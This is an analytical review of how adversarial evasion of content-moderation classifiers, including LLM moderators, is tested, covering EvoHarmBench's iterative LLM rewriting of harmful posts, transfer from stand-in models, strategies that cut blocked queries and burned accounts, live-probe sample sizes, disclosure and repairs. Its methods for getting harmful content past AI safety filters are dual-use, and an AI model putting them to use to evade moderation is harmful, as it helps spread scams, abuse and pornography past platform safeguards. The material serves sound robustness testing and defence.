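ALPACAS has the same limitation. Its records include the type of content, such as "live video", but not the words or pictures. The reviewer's decision is also one of the inputs. An adversarial input works by changing that decision, so a test that supplies the decision can't measure resistance to evasion.

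ALPACAS found faults in Meta's moderation systems, including problems with starting up, logging and updating. Tuli and colleagues don't say how many there were or describe them in detail, because they don't want to help people with harmful intentions. Such faults can matter as much as a weak classifier, since a database or logging error can stop the platform from acting on a violation it has correctly identified.

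The final tests are better at finding new faults than old ones. If part of the system was already broken when ALPACAS was selecting tests, a test of that part would have kept failing and been discarded. ALPACAS also treats the original reviewers' decisions as correct. If they had wrongly deleted a harmless video, the platform would have to repeat the mistake to pass the test.

Tuli and colleagues suggest extending ALPACAS to classifiers and, separately, changing one detail of a recorded case to see how the platform would respond. Together, these changes could turn ALPACAS into an adversarial test. A bot would post an altered copy of a known violation, and the real classifier, rather than another bot, would decide what to do with it. But the program would also need to check that the altered copy kept the original's intent, which replaying a record can't do.

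### Accounts with a history

Platforms may treat an established account differently from a new one, so a realistic test needs both. *Enhancing Testing at Meta with Rich-State Simulated Populations* (Alshahwan, Blasi and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta has built large populations of test accounts with histories of posts, messages and friendships. One of these, the Test Universe, had about 82,000 accounts in August 2023. More than 21,000 employees had taken over an account in it to try out features by hand.

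The researchers ran automated tests on five Meta apps, using both accounts with histories and blank accounts. Over ten versions of each app, the tests found 560 crashes with the accounts that had histories and 260 with the blank ones. Tests with blank accounts found no crashes that the others missed, but they reached some code that the others didn't, such as the steps for welcoming new users.

Alshahwan and colleagues counted crashes and measured how much of the code each test reached, so their results are not direct evidence about moderation. But they suggest that tests using only new accounts, such as Qiwei and colleagues' test of reporting on X, may miss some of a platform's behaviour.

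It is harder to show that the bots behave like people. In *Measurement challenges for cyber cyber digital twins* (2021), Bojarczuk, Dvortsova and colleagues, who worked on WW, discuss how to check a simulation's results as an open problem.

### Simulating the platform as well as its users

SimSoM is a much simpler simulation that doesn't need any platform's code. Its users follow one another, see a feed of trending posts and posts from people they follow, and either write something new or share what they see. Each post is a set of numbers for qualities such as credibility and appeal, with no words or pictures. *If It Looks Like a User* (Verdolotti, Nogara and colleagues, 2026) adjusted SimSoM to resemble a real network, then used it to study what happens when a platform bans accounts.

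The real data consisted of 819,952 posts and reshares about Covid-19 vaccines by 74,234 Italian-language Twitter users, from December 2020 to November 2021. The researchers rated each item by the reliability of the website it linked to, and labeled items below a set score as low-quality.

They fitted the model in three steps. They began with how active people are, since a few users post constantly and most hardly at all. Each simulated user's expected activity on a given day is:

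*expected actions = user's average rate × user's current state × network's current state*

The two "states" drift up and down at random, producing busy and quiet periods. A search program tried different settings for the rates and the drift, and favoured those that best matched the real daily totals, the spread of activity between users and how activity carried over from one day to the next. To model post quality, the researchers compared 5,040 combinations of settings and ended up with 18% of users posting mainly low-quality material. They also set up the simulation so that active users tend to have more followers and post slightly less reliable material.

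| Measure | Real data | Simulation (average of 50 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Posts and reshares | 819,952 | 973,539 |
| Share that are original posts | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| Median actions per user | 1 | 3.0 |
| Inequality of activity (0 = equal, 1 = one user does everything) | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Median time until a post's first reshare | 0.1 hours | 4.9 hours |

The overall pattern is similar, though partly because the researchers tuned the model to this data. The model's reshares are too slow because it handles users in turn and so can't reproduce instant reactions. Verdolotti and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect their results, which are daily averages over four months. But it would matter to anyone using the model to study how quickly a platform needs to remove a post.

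### What the validation covers

In a more demanding check, the researchers used four methods to rank the accounts that spread the most low-quality material. They deleted accounts in ranked order from both the real and simulated data, measuring how much low-quality resharing remained. For all four methods, resharing declined at similar rates in both datasets. This is better evidence than the match in overall activity because the researchers hadn't specified in the model which accounts should become influential.

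However, this comparison used old Twitter data with accounts deleted, not data from actual bans, so everyone else's behaviour was unchanged. The check therefore supports the model's estimate of how much resharing depends on a few accounts, but not its predictions of how the remaining users would react to a ban.

The main experiment examined those reactions. In 30 simulated networks of 50,000 users, the researchers banned the five top-ranked accounts on day 186 of 306 and let the simulation continue. They compared the result with a static estimate, which they made by deleting the same accounts' later activity from a run without a ban. The table shows the fall in the share of low-quality content, in percentage points.

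| How the researchers ranked the accounts | Static estimate | Ban during the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| TASH-Index (influence, with more weight on recent activity) | 7.5 | 5.9 |
| Random Forest (a model trained on users' behaviour) | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| Number of low-quality reshares | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Similarity to other users' resharing | 0.3 | 0.4 |

For the TASH-Index, about a fifth of the expected benefit disappeared when the other users could react, because they shared low-quality posts from other sources instead. The difference for Random Forest was smaller and only just statistically significant (p = 0.05). The last two methods chose accounts whose removal made little difference either way.

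Verdolotti and colleagues conclude that a static estimate should be read as an upper limit on what a ban can achieve. Other users plausibly fill part of the gap left by banned users, but the size of this effect depends on SimSoM's rules for what users see and share, which the study did not test against a real ban. The model also leaves out banned users who return under a new name, who could further reduce the benefit of a ban on a real platform.

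SimSoM can't be used to test whether disguising a post gets it past moderation, because its posts have no content to disguise. A researcher could take the success rate from an API test, use it as each violating post's chance of getting past moderation, and simulate how far the missed posts would spread. But the simulation would take that rate as given, just as ALPACAS takes the reviewer's decision as given, so the researcher couldn't use it to find out if the rate was wrong.

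## How well does a simulated search predict failures on a live service?

Suppose the kite club's search gets 80 of its 100 turnip advertisements past the stand-in. The club can conclude that 80 of them would get onto its forum only if the stand-in makes the same mistakes as the real filter, the program is about as skilled and well informed as real evaders, the advertisements are typical, and the judge agrees with human readers.

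Jian and colleagues checked some of these assumptions for EvoHarmBench, which has an average success rate of 80.3%. They compared one simulation with another and didn't submit any rewrites to a live platform, so that rate may not hold on a live service.

### When the target changes

The researchers measured transfer by taking 1,000 final rewrites developed against each of three models and submitting them to the other two without further revision. The last column gives the share of unaltered texts that the second model missed.

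| Developed against | Tested on | Success on first model | Success on second model | Missed without rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.6% | 50.3% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.6% | 55.4% | 37.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | 72.3% | 48.7% | 31.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 52.9% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | 75.0% | 52.8% | 31.7% |
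| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 52.5% | 36.2% |

Jian and colleagues divide the second success rate by the first and report that the rewrites kept 65.7% to 73.2% of their success. That ratio overstates the transfer, because the second model would have missed about a third of the texts anyway. GPT-5.5, for example, missed 31.7% of the unaltered texts and 48.7% of the rewrites developed against Claude, a rise of 17 percentage points. A search aimed at GPT-5.5 itself produced a rise of 41 points. Across the six pairs, rewrites developed against another model produced roughly 40% to 50% of the rise that a direct search did. These shares are approximate because the miss rates come from all 5,002 texts, not from the samples of 1,000.

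The models share some weaknesses, but the conditions favoured transfer because all three are large general models with the same written moderation instructions. A platform would have its own rules and might use a classifier trained for moderation. Even the imitation models that Shen and colleagues trained to copy particular systems predicted poorly which altered texts would pass.

The most systematic evidence on mismatched models comes from image classifiers. Alecci, Conti and colleagues began the work in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) after they tried to test large companies' APIs and didn't know what data or model to build a stand-in from. They trained 72 classifiers on tasks such as telling cats from dogs, varying the source of the training pictures (Bing or Google), the design of the model, and the balance between the two classes. They then attacked each classifier with pictures altered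 to fool the others, in almost 13,000 tests.

Differences in design between the stand-in and the target reduced the attacks' success the most. Attacks calculated from the stand-in's internals worked best when the two had the same design, even if their training pictures came from different sources, and mostly failed when the designs differed. Since platforms seldom publish their designs, an outsider usually can't tell whether the stand-in's design matches the target's.

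Two other results are more favourable to transfer. Attacks transferred better on tasks where classifiers made more mistakes, and moderation classifiers make many. When one class made up only a fifth of the training pictures, it was easier to disguise a picture from that class as one from the common class than the reverse. Violations are usually the rare class, although an operator may balance its training data. However, pictures of cats and dogs are very different from disguised gambling advertisements, and a language model's rewrites may depend much less on the target's design than calculated changes to pixels do.

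Simple changes such as blurring beat the calculated attacks in 24% to 30% of comparisons, mostly where the designs differed. A tester who knows little about the target may therefore gain little from a stand-in. Alecci and colleagues (2026) cite these results and *DUMB and DUMBer* (Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that transfer weakens under realistic mismatches. They test commercial services directly with simple changes. But one real service can also be a poor guide to another. Colour inversion, for example, produced very different results on Amazon's and Google's services.

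EvoHarmBench's transfer check varied the model but did not separately vary the instructions or the training data. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) uses a design that would suit moderation better. It covers attackers that match the target's data, its model, both or neither.

### When the attacker changes

In EvoHarmBench's main tests, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp rewrote the texts, diagnosed failures and judged whether the rewrites kept the original meaning. Jian and colleagues replaced it for all three tasks with Qwen3-32B and then with GPT-5.5, keeping Gemini 3.1 Pro as the target. The table gives the success rates.

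| Kind of text | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Qwen3-32B | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 94.3% | 51.3% | 14.4% |
| Traffic diversion | 81.6% | 35.1% | 10.1% |
| Spam | 72.4% | 53.8% | 27.1% |
| Gambling and fraud | 71.2% | 35.3% | 7.1% |
| Abuse | 48.3% | 24.0% | 1.2% |
| All texts | 73.0% | 39.9% | 12.3% |

Gemini was the moderator in every column, so a tester with only one attacking model could have judged it very weak or very strong, depending on the attacker. Gemini had missed 37.1% of the texts before any rewriting. Twelve rounds with Qwen3-32B scored barely higher than that, and the GPT-5.5 attack scored much lower.

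GPT-5.5's 12.3% success rate is a poor measure of its skill because it mostly reflects the model's unwillingness to help. For 79.5% of requests, it refused, wrote something that complied with the rules, or returned a warning. It produced usable attempts for the remaining 20.5%, and about three in five of those succeeded, though the texts it agreed to rewrite may have been unusually easy. An evader who met that many refusals would switch to another model or write the text by hand.

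The result for Qwen3-32B is harder to explain, because the judge changed along with the rewriter. Qwen may have written worse disguises, or it may have given lower ratings to disguises that DeepSeek would have accepted. Having one judge rate all three sets of rewrites would have separated the two explanations.

The comparison also doesn't show which attacker is most like a person. The people who wrote the 5,002 texts got every one past a platform, but nobody recorded how many attempts they made, so the researchers can't say whether twelve rounds with DeepSeek represent a typical evader, an expert or someone more capable than either.

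### When blocked attempts are expensive

The simulated attacker can fail any number of times, and it receives the moderator's reasons as well as the verdicts. Jian and colleagues don't report a run in which it received only the verdicts, so how much the reasons help it is unknown.

On a live service, a blocked post can lead to a suspension. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that researchers should therefore stop counting all queries equally. They define the cost of an attack as:

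*cost = all queries × basic cost + blocked queries × penalty for a block*

The basic cost, which covers things like time and bandwidth, is usually tiny, but the penalty can include the price of a new account. The researchers examined five existing attacks that rely only on an image classifier's verdict and found that the classifier would block at least half of the queries in each.

The title of Debenedetti and colleagues' paper refers to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. In a 100-floor building, repeatedly halving the range takes about seven drops but may break several eggs, while climbing one floor at a time from the bottom may take 100 drops but breaks only one. An attacker looking for the smallest change that gets a picture past a classifier faces the same choice, with blocked queries as the broken eggs. The team modified existing attacks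 to make more harmless queries and fewer blocked ones.

They tested one attack on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures. To reach the same typical amount of visible change, the two versions needed these numbers of queries per picture:

| Version of the attack | All queries | Blocked queries | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 225 | 172 | about 25 |
| Altered to avoid blocks | 311 | 79 | about 12 |

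The original looks better than the altered version if every query counts equally, but worse if blocks carry a heavy penalty. The researchers estimated the number of accounts by assuming that an attacker abandons each one after seven violations, the point at which Meta's 2023 rules imposed a one-day restriction. The detector itself charged the same for every query and penalised nobody, so the experiment didn't test a live platform's defences. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) extends the approach to any relative weighting of queries and blocks, since the best attack on a strict platform may be a poor choice on a lenient one.

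EvoHarmBench doesn't count blocked attempts, but a search uses about 280 verdicts on an average cluster. If the moderator blocked 30% of them, the search would incur roughly 84 violations, or 12 accounts at seven violations each. One angry user would probably give up long before then, but a gambling promoter might continue, because the finished strategy would work for a whole family of advertisements and the promoter could buy more accounts.

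An attacker can also avoid the penalties by searching against a stand-in model and posting only the finished texts. Debenedetti and colleagues note that this attack makes no blocked queries during the search but succeeds less often. The comparable figure in EvoHarmBench is a transfer rate of 49% to 55%, compared with about 73% for a search aimed directly at the same three models. Training a model to imitate the real service exposes the attacker to some of the penalties again, because they have to send the service violating examples to learn how it labels them.

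The transfer rate is therefore more relevant to an attacker who can't risk many blocks. The higher rate applies to an attacker who can fail repeatedly on the target system without penalty.

### How typical are the examples?

EvoHarmBench contains only disguised texts that platforms missed and users reported. It leaves out the disguises that platforms catch, which would make moderation look worse than it is on disguised posts in general. It also leaves out disguised posts that nobody reported, perhaps because readers didn't understand them or welcomed what they offered. Those could be the most effective disguises, so the net effect of the selection is uncertain.

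The mix of violations also affects the overall success rate, and the equal split between categories doesn't reflect real traffic. Averaged over the seven leading models, success rates were 91.7% for pornography, 89.8% for gambling and fraud, 82.2% for traffic diversion, 78.0% for spam and 62.5% for abuse. With the same moderators and attacker, the overall rate would be about 67% on a service where abuse made up 80% of the disguised posts and the other categories 5% each. It would be about 89% if pornography made up the 80%.

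The moderators' lenient instructions are a separate problem. Jian and colleagues reply that the instructions were the same before and after the search. This is a good defence of the rise from 38.4% to 80.3%, but it doesn't justify using 80.3% as an estimate for a stricter platform. The instructions may also have turned some correct decisions into failures. Under the traffic diversion instructions, a vague invitation to get in touch isn't a violation unless it includes a way to do so. Yet the judge uses a separate scale for originals without contact details, such as subtle advertising, and awards points if the promotional purpose survives. A moderator that followed its instructions exactly and approved such a text could therefore be counted as having failed.

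The judge also checks whether the rewrite still breaks the rule, which should exclude some of these cases. The test on unaltered texts had no such check and counted every pass as a miss, so the 38.4% may also include some correct decisions.

### Does the judge agree with people?

Jian and colleagues compared the judge's ratings with human decisions on 438 rewrites that had passed moderation. Two people labelled each rewrite, and a supervisor made the final decision.

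| Judge's rating | Still harmful, according to people | Not harmful, according to people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or higher | 228 | 44 | 272 |
| Below 0.5 | 128 | 38 | 166 |
| Total | 356 | 82 | 438 |

Of the 272 rewrites that the judge scored at 0.5 or higher, the cut-off for a success, people considered 228 harmful, a precision of 83.8%. People considered 356 rewrites harmful in total, so the judge's recall was only 64.0%. Overall, the judge agreed with people on 60.7% of rewrites. Jian and colleagues acknowledge that labelling every rewrite harmful would have produced 81.3% agreement.

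The rating is a poor predictor of whether people will find a rewrite harmful. People found 84% of the high-rated rewrites and 77% of the low-rated ones harmful, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). This affects the search as well as the final count, because the program uses these ratings to decide which strategies to keep.

The 64.0% and 81.3% figures describe the sample rather than the benchmark. The researchers say they drew equal numbers of high-rated and low-rated rewrites, but at least 80% of rewrites in the main results for the leading models had high ratings. If the judge's error rates were the same on those results, its recall would be at least 82%.

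The published counts also conflict with the sampling plan. Jian and colleagues planned to take 20 high-rated rewrites from each of 13 models, which gives 260 at most, and they then removed those that moderators had blocked. The table has 272, and they don't explain the difference, so every figure based on this table is provisional.

The judge has another advantage over real readers because it sees the original text next to the rewrite, while someone scrolling through a feed sees only the rewrite. The first instruction to the rewriting model likewise asks for a disguise that someone who has seen the original can connect to it. Yang and colleagues set a harder test by asking people to find the message in the altered text alone. Some of EvoHarmBench's successes might fail that test, which would make them useless for selling anything to real readers.

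### Is 80.3% a lower bound?

Jian and colleagues' claim that their success rates are a lower bound depends on the judge having rated some harmful rewrites too low. But the main results contain far fewer low-rated rewrites than the validation sample, so those errors affect the main results less.

The human decisions make it possible to recalculate the rate. If *R* is the share of all rewrites that the benchmark counts as successes, and *U* is the share that passed moderation with a rating below 0.5, then:

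*success according to people = 0.838 × R + 0.771 × U*

The first number is the share of high-rated rewrites that people found harmful, and the second is the share of low-rated ones. With *R* at 80.3%, the first term is 67.3%. The published results don't give *U*, because they don't separate blocked rewrites from those that passed with a low rating. The total ranges from 67.3% if moderators blocked all the remaining rewrites (*U* = 0) to 82.5% if they blocked none (*U* = 19.7%).

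The true figure could therefore be well below 80.3%. It would reach 80.3% only if *U* were at least 16.8%, which would mean that the moderators blocked fewer than 3% of the final rewrites. The validation sample suggests that they blocked more, since only 166 of the 260 low-rated rewrites that the researchers say they drew had passed. This evidence is weak because the counts conflict.

The claim fails for the most vulnerable models, whatever the value of *U*. GLM 5.1's success rate was 88.8%, but the formula gives only 83.1% even if the model blocked nothing. The same is true of any model with a reported rate above about 82.7%, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

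These calculations apply the same error rates to every model, and the human check pooled results from all 13 models, including six small ones. The precision estimate has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The claim could hold for some of the stronger moderators, but the validation doesn't guarantee it for any of them.

### What can a tester use the results for?

A simulated search is best used to find weaknesses. An operator that attacks a copy of its own classifier doesn't need the attacks to transfer to a different model, and one readable text that gets past the copy is enough to show a fault. The simulated attacker's unrealistic advantages help here because they make the search more likely to find one. For an outsider, each result is only a possible weakness that still needs testing on the live service, since many rewrites that get past one model fail on another.

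A search that finds few failures is much weaker evidence than one that finds many. A tester who used only Qwen3-32B as the attacker might have concluded that rewriting barely affected Gemini, but the DeepSeek attack showed a larger effect.

It is reasonable to rank systems by their results in a simulated search, within limits. EvoHarmBench tested all the moderators with the same starting texts, attacking model and number of rounds, so the gap between Gemini at 73.0% and GLM 5.1 at 88.8% probably reflects a real difference against that attacker. The results don't show whether the order would be the same against another attacker, because EvoHarmBench changed the attacker for only one target.

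Jian and colleagues call Gemini the strongest moderator, but GPT-5.5 and Claude were within 0.2 points of it, a gap too small to mean much. Gemini also let through more of the borrowed rewrites than the other model in both direct comparisons (55.4% against Claude's 50.3%, and 52.9% against GPT-5.5's 48.7%). The best choice also depends on what a service needs to block. The search succeeded on 97.7% of gambling and fraud texts against GPT-5.5 and 71.2% against Gemini, while their results for abuse were almost the same. None of these rankings accounts for harmless posts blocked by mistake.

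The results don't support an estimate of a live failure rate. Changing the attacker moved one model's result by 60 points, changing the mix of violations could move the average by more than 20, and human checking could lower it by as much as 13. Some differences between the simulation and a live service would raise the failure rate and others would lower it, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. A platform might let through far fewer than 80% of such rewrites because it suspends accounts quickly, or more than 80% because it acts only on near-certain violations.

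## How can simulated and live tests be combined, and do repairs last?

Testers can combine simulated and live tests by searching for adversarial inputs offline first, then sending a small sample of them to the live service. The table shows one way to do this in six stages. It combines methods that researchers have mostly used separately and is not an established standard. The decision rules in the last column are judgement calls.

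| Stage | What the tester does | When to stop or go back |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Offline search | Attacks a stand-in target | If nothing passes, try a stronger attacker before calling the system robust |
| 2. Human check | Asks people to read the rewrites without seeing the originals | If many rewrites no longer break the rule, use a stricter judge and search again |
| 3. Authorised copy or API | Submits the surviving rewrites and their unaltered originals | If the rewrites pass no more often than the originals, return to stage 1 with a better stand-in |
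| 4. Small live sample | Posts a random selection, with the operator's permission | Stop if bystanders see harmful posts or the operator withdraws permission |
| 5. Disclosure | Gives the operator the findings | Go straight to this stage from any earlier one if the weakness could cause serious harm |
| 6. Repair and retest | Runs a fresh search after the operator's repair | If the search succeeds about as often as before, or wrongful blocks rise, the operator should try another repair |

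Suppose the kite club's search gets altered versions of 80 out of 100 turnip advertisements past its stand-in filter. Volunteers who haven't seen the originals recognise 60 of the 80 as turnip advertisements, so the club drops the other 20. It submits the 60 to an exact copy of the forum's filter, and 30 pass, compared with six of the same advertisements in their original form. The filter does have a weakness, though a much smaller one than the stand-in suggested, and the club can start repairing it right away. The club needs a live sample only if it also wants to know whether moderators and members would catch the 30 that the filter misses.

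### What regulators have published

Ofcom found that many services' risk assessments gave limited detail about how the services test their own moderation, according to techUK's *Ofcom publishes first post OSA assessment of the tech sector*.

Ofcom's *Minimum Standards of Accuracy in the Detection of Terrorism and CSEA Content* (2026) may be the nearest thing to an official protocol. It is a draft that still needs a Secretary of State's approval, and it covers only tools that Ofcom could order a service to use to detect terrorism or child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content. A developer submits written evidence, and assessors score each answer five, one or zero. One objective requires the tool to respond effectively to a wide range of adversarial attacks, but the draft sets no maximum attack success rate.

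The pass mark for that objective is 40 out of 100. If Ofcom asked four questions under it, a developer could pass with one full answer and three that had notable limitations, since 5 + 1 + 1 + 1 is 8 points out of 20. The developer would still need 60 out of 100 across all the robustness questions.

Ofcom's *Technology notices consultation* suggested that tools passing the audit might also have to undergo independent performance testing. Ofcom rejected mandatory independent testing for now, citing legal, technical and cost concerns, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). A developer's evidence can therefore come largely from its own tests, although some example questions in Ofcom's *Technical information relating to minimum standards of accuracy proposals* (2026) reserve full marks for independently verified results.

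### How many live probes are enough?

A live probe is one altered post sent to the real service. To estimate a pass rate *p* to within a margin *d* at 95% confidence, a tester needs about this many independent probes:

*n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²*

The sample size *n* is 96 for a rate near 50% and a margin of 10 percentage points. The same sample size gives a smaller margin for higher or lower rates.

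A different calculation applies when every probe is blocked. If the true pass rate were *p*, the chance of *n* blocked probes in a row would be *(1 − p)ⁿ*. The upper bound on the pass rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For 300 probes, that bound is about 1%.

| Independent probes | Margin for a rate near 50% | Upper bound if none pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14 points | 5.8% |
| 96 | 10 points | 3.1% |
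| 300 | 6 points | 1.0% |

These figures apply only to the collection from which the tester drew the probes, such as the final rewrites of one search, and not to disguised posts in general.

Showing that a rate is very low also uses up accounts. If each account lasts for seven violations, as Debenedetti and colleagues assumed, 300 blocked posts would use up 43 accounts, which the operator would have to agree to restore.

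### Why near-duplicates count for less

Both calculations assume that each probe's result is independent of the others. Near-duplicates break that assumption, because a filter that catches one will probably catch the others. When Jian and colleagues repeated their search on 20 clusters of similar texts, success rates ranged from 40% to 100% by cluster, which suggests that texts in the same cluster tend to pass or fail together.

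If a tester sends *n* probes in groups of *m* similar posts, a standard approximation for the number of independent probes they are worth is:

*effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)*

Here *r* measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). Suppose the 96 probes consist of eight rewrites from each of 12 strategies, and *r* is 0.5. They then give about as much information as 21 independent probes, and the margin of error grows from 10 percentage points to 21.

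The effect can be even larger when every probe in a run is blocked. If 300 probes are 20 near-copies of each of 15 posts, and copies of the same post always share the same result, the tester has effectively tested only 15 posts. The upper bound is then about 18% instead of 1%.

Sending one rewrite from each of many strategies is therefore better than sending many rewrites from a few. One rewrite from each of EvoHarmBench's 47 original groups would give a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. A shared account can also link otherwise unrelated probes, because one suspension may remove them all.

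### Fixing the predictions first

Before posting anything, the tester should write down which items to send, what counts as passing, how long to wait before checking, and what pass rate to expect. Otherwise the results can influence those choices. If 40 of 96 posts are still visible after an hour but only 25 after two days, a tester who has seen both numbers can report whichever is closer to the simulated result.

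Predictions for individual posts are more useful than a single overall rate. Suppose the tester sends the live service 48 rewrites that the API passed and 48 that it blocked. If 60% of the first group and 20% of the second get through, the API is a good predictor of which posts will pass. If 40% of each group gets through, the API has no predictive value, although the overall rate is 40% in both cases. Testing only rewrites that passed the API couldn't reveal this difference, because there would be no blocked rewrites for comparison.

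The tester can leave a dated copy of the predictions with someone outside the project, such as an ethics board, so that others can check that the predictions came before the live sample. The operator's moderation team shouldn't see the list of posts until the live sample is over, because the team could start blocking those posts.

### Telling the operator

Before the live stage begins, the tester and operator should agree on how to report findings. HackerOne, whose AI safe harbour covers robustness problems, advises researchers to ask about borderline conduct before they engage in it. It also warns organisations against making protection depend on terms that a researcher accepts only when submitting a report, because that leaves it unclear whether the earlier testing is protected.

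The operator needs the altered posts, the time of each attempt, the verdicts and the results for harmless controls, because it couldn't reproduce the failures from a success rate alone.

A tester could describe every strategy to the operator but hold back half of the examples until after the repair. If the repaired filter blocks the examples the operator has seen but misses the ones held back, the operator has probably fixed only those examples and not the weakness. This delay would be hard to justify for threats or other material that could cause serious harm, where the operator should get everything at once.

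### Does retraining work?

For MTTM, Wang and colleagues tried the most direct repair, retraining a classifier on altered messages that had got past it. They first trained a BERT model on about 14,900 English tweets. Then they added 300 of these altered messages, labelled them toxic, and trained the model again. The table gives the share of altered messages that got past the model for selected alterations.

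| Kind of alteration | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Similar-looking characters | 71.3% | 0% |
| Swapped characters | 45.6% | 3.0% |
| Words that sound the same | 62.5% | 3.1% |
| Words in another language | 76.2% | 5.9% |
| Surrounding harmless text | 12.0% | 0% |
| Combined alterations | 81.4% | 3.5% |

Across all the alterations, the rates fell from 12.0–81.4% to 0–5.9%. Accuracy on the original test set fell only slightly, from 91.5% to 91.2%. Wang and colleagues couldn't retrain the commercial products because they had no access to the underlying models.

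Jian and colleagues' training on ordinary moderation data was much less successful. They used 5,000 posts from a real platform, half harmful and half harmless. The table shows the success rates of a twelve-round attack search against each small model before and after training.

| Kind of text | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 98.6% → 79.0% | 98.6% → 89.9% | 97.7% → 96.4% |
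| Abuse | 98.3% → 94.4% | 93.2% → 92.5% | 96.8% → 97.0% |
| Spam | 83.6% → 85.2% | 85.0% → 86.7% | 72.3% → 84.4% |
| Gambling and fraud | 99.7% → 99.9% | 99.5% → 99.8% | 99.3% → 99.9% |
| Traffic diversion | 83.5% → 86.9% | 81.7% → 88.3% | 88.6% → 86.9% |
| All texts | 92.2% → 89.1% | 91.2% → 91.4% | 90.6% → 92.5% |

Training made Qwen3-4B noticeably harder to evade with pornography, but slightly easier to evade with spam and traffic diversion. The overall rise of 0.2 points for Qwen3-8B is within the variation Jian and colleagues found when they repeated searches.

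The two studies used different training data and different retests, so their results don't contradict each other. Wang and colleagues trained their model on its own failures and retested it with the same kinds of alteration. Most of those alterations apply to a list of 20 target words, so the model may have learned many of the disguised words that appeared again in the retest. Jian and colleagues trained their models on ordinary moderation data, not selected for disguises that fooled those models. In their retest, the attacker could search for whatever the trained model still missed.

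Neither study trained a model on the results of an adaptive search and then searched again, which is the experiment an operator would most like to see. A model could get much better at catching known disguises while barely improving against someone who keeps revising theirs.

The added training messages in MTTM may also have made the model flag more harmless posts. All 300 were both disguised and toxic, so the model could have learned to treat any disguise as toxic. The original test set wouldn't reveal this unless it contained many harmless posts with unusual spellings. The model that Li and colleagues trained on disguised images did block more harmless pictures than before.

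### Switching off part of a model

An operator can also try to repair a classifier without retraining it. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) looked for attention heads that made toxicity classifiers easier to fool. Attention heads are small components that a language model uses to relate the words in a text to one another.

The researchers trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, each with 144 attention heads, separately on Jigsaw, a dataset of Wikipedia comments, and ToxiGen. A white-box attack then replaced words until the classifiers gave the wrong label. The researchers switched off one head at a time and measured each model's accuracy on the altered texts. Switching off a single head in the RoBERTa model trained on Jigsaw raised its accuracy by 70.4 percentage points, from almost zero. For each ToxiGen model, the largest gain from switching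 off one head was about 24 points.

They also compared switching off two heads with two kinds of retraining. Adversarial training slightly shifts the model's internal representation of each text in a direction that increases the model's error, and data augmentation adds altered texts to the training set. The table gives accuracy on altered texts.

| Model and data | No repair | Two heads off | Adversarial training | Data augmentation |
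|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 0% | 66.0% | 42.7% | 65.8% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 0% | 73.1% | 69.0% | 59.1% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 0.2% | 29.1% | 35.0% | 45.3% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 0% | 29.8% | 38.7% | 58.9% |

Head suppression worked best on Jigsaw and lowered accuracy on unaltered comments by less than one point, while augmentation lowered it by 6 to 11 points. On ToxiGen, augmentation worked best and slightly improved accuracy on unaltered text. Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute the difference to the Jigsaw models' heavy reliance on one head, which both does the classifying and makes them vulnerable to the attack, whereas the ToxiGen models spread classification across many heads.

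A simpler explanation for much of the Jigsaw result is that most of the successful attacks made harmless comments look toxic, rather than helping toxic comments evade detection. Only 583 of the 7,400 Jigsaw comments were originally toxic. The attack succeeded on 2,415 comments against RoBERTa, so at least 76% of the successes were false alarms. For BERT, the share was at least 88%. On those successful attacks, a model that labeled every comment harmless would beat head suppression.

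The heads that the researchers switched off also seem to detect toxicity. When 90% of the unaltered Jigsaw comments in a test were toxic, switching off two heads lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 36.9 points. An operator who made this repair could let through more violations, including undisguised ones.

The RoBERTa test on ToxiGen is a better guide to evasion because about 45% of the altered texts were toxic. RoBERTa classified twice as many altered texts correctly with augmentation as with head suppression. Furniturewala and Zubiaga also tested Llama Guard 2, a larger safety model, and found that switching off one head raised its score on altered ToxiGen texts by 37.3 points. They didn't measure how this affected its performance on ordinary text.

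Adversarial training was unstable on Jigsaw. BERT's accuracy on altered comments fell from 42.7% to 10.9% after one more pass through the training data, and RoBERTa's fell from 69.0% to 12.4%. The table reports each model's best pass, so an operator who stopped training at the wrong time would have a much weaker filter than the table shows.

### Retesting after a repair

To check that they hadn't chosen heads to suit particular examples, Furniturewala and Zubiaga identified the heads using half of the altered texts and tested them on the other half. The results differed by no more than one point. But both halves came from attacks on the original models, and an attacker who knew about the repair could attack the repaired model instead.

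A retest should begin with the old failures, because a repair that doesn't block them hasn't worked. The tester then needs to run a new search with the same attacker, starting texts and number of rounds as before, so that the two success rates are comparable. The retest should also include altered harmless posts.

Suppose the kite club retrains its filter, which now blocks all 30 of the advertisements it had missed. If a new search gets another 28 through, the filter has learned little beyond the old examples. If the new search gets only five through but the filter also blocks "I boiled turnips for dinner" whenever somebody misspells it, the repair has reduced missed advertisements but increased wrongful blocks. In either case, the club should revise the repair.

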